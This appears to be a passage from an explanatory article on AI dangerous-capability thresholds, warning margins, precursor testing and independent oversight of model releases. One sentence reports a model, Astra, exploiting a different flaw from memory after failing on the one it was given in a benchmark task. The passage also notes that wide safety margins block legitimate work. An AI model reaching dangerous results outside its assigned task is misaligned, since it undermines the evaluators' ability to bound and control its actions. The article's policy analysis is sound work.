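Another design adds a warning level below the dangerous one. Google reported in spring 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed the warning level for cybersecurity. The company thought a later version might reach the dangerous level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues want all thresholds to include a margin for uncertainty, and the EU's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to include one.

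The right margin between the warning score and the dangerous score depends on how fast models improve, how long safeguards take to build, and how far off a test can be. Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous, scores rise by up to 4 points between tests, and a test can be wrong by 4 points. A model might score just below the warning level, so one interval could pass before the next test triggers the warning. If safeguards then take two more intervals to build, the warning should be at 60 − 3 × 4 − 4, or 44.

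There is no exact point where the warning level belongs either, but a mistake about it is less serious. If 44 should have been 46, the company starts work slightly too early. The main objection to a warning level is that progress may not be gradual enough for it to help. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of tests, and its first Critical model in cybersecurity came only seven months after its first High one. Wide margins also block legitimate work. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, while it tries to reduce false alarms.

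gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* makes a related case for several warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2. If the only threshold describes a complete ability, any remaining weakness is a reason to say that a model has not crossed it. A lower level would need less evidence. This is a fair description of how Anthropic reasoned about Opus 5.5, but more levels also mean more borderline cases, and staff may stop taking warnings seriously if nothing follows from most of them.

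### Watching for the abilities that come first

Testers can also look for precursors, abilities that a model would need before it could do something dangerous. OpenAI expects models to improve at debugging before they improve at AI research in general, so it tests whether they can find 41 real bugs that took its researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that Astra found about 32 of them and was still below the High level.

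If an ability is necessary for a danger, its absence is good evidence of safety, and a steady rise in it gives early warning. With only 41 bugs in the test, though, chance could easily move the score by 12 points either way. Finding such a precursor ability doesn't show that the danger has arrived, so a company that stopped at every one would stop far too often.

A model may also reach the dangerous result without the expected ability. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it exploited another from memory. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considers Opus 5 limited partly because it wastes effort checking its own work and overcomplicates tasks. A person working with the model might correct both faults, so a missing ability is reassuring only if neither people nor other software can supply it.

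### Who should decide?

In all these cases the developer chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether its model had crossed them. Newman and colleagues argue that companies should not decide alone what is "safe enough" when everyone else shares the risk. Food and drug companies, by comparison, can't approve their own products without outside scrutiny. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds and test the models, and to be able to refuse a release. They don't consider a body independent if almost all its money comes from the developers.

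An outside body would have less to gain than the developer from calling a borderline model safe. But it would usually know less about the model, and might take months to make a decision that a company makes in days. A government could also favour its own country's developers, or reject useful models because officials get more blame for an accident than for a delay.

Better access would help with the first problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the unpublished material that Anthropic shared with METR for a report on automated research, including an internal review and some results from monitoring for faster progress, so METR could judge more than the public evidence. METR could publish its disagreements, but it had no power to delay a release, and its access depended on Anthropic's consent.
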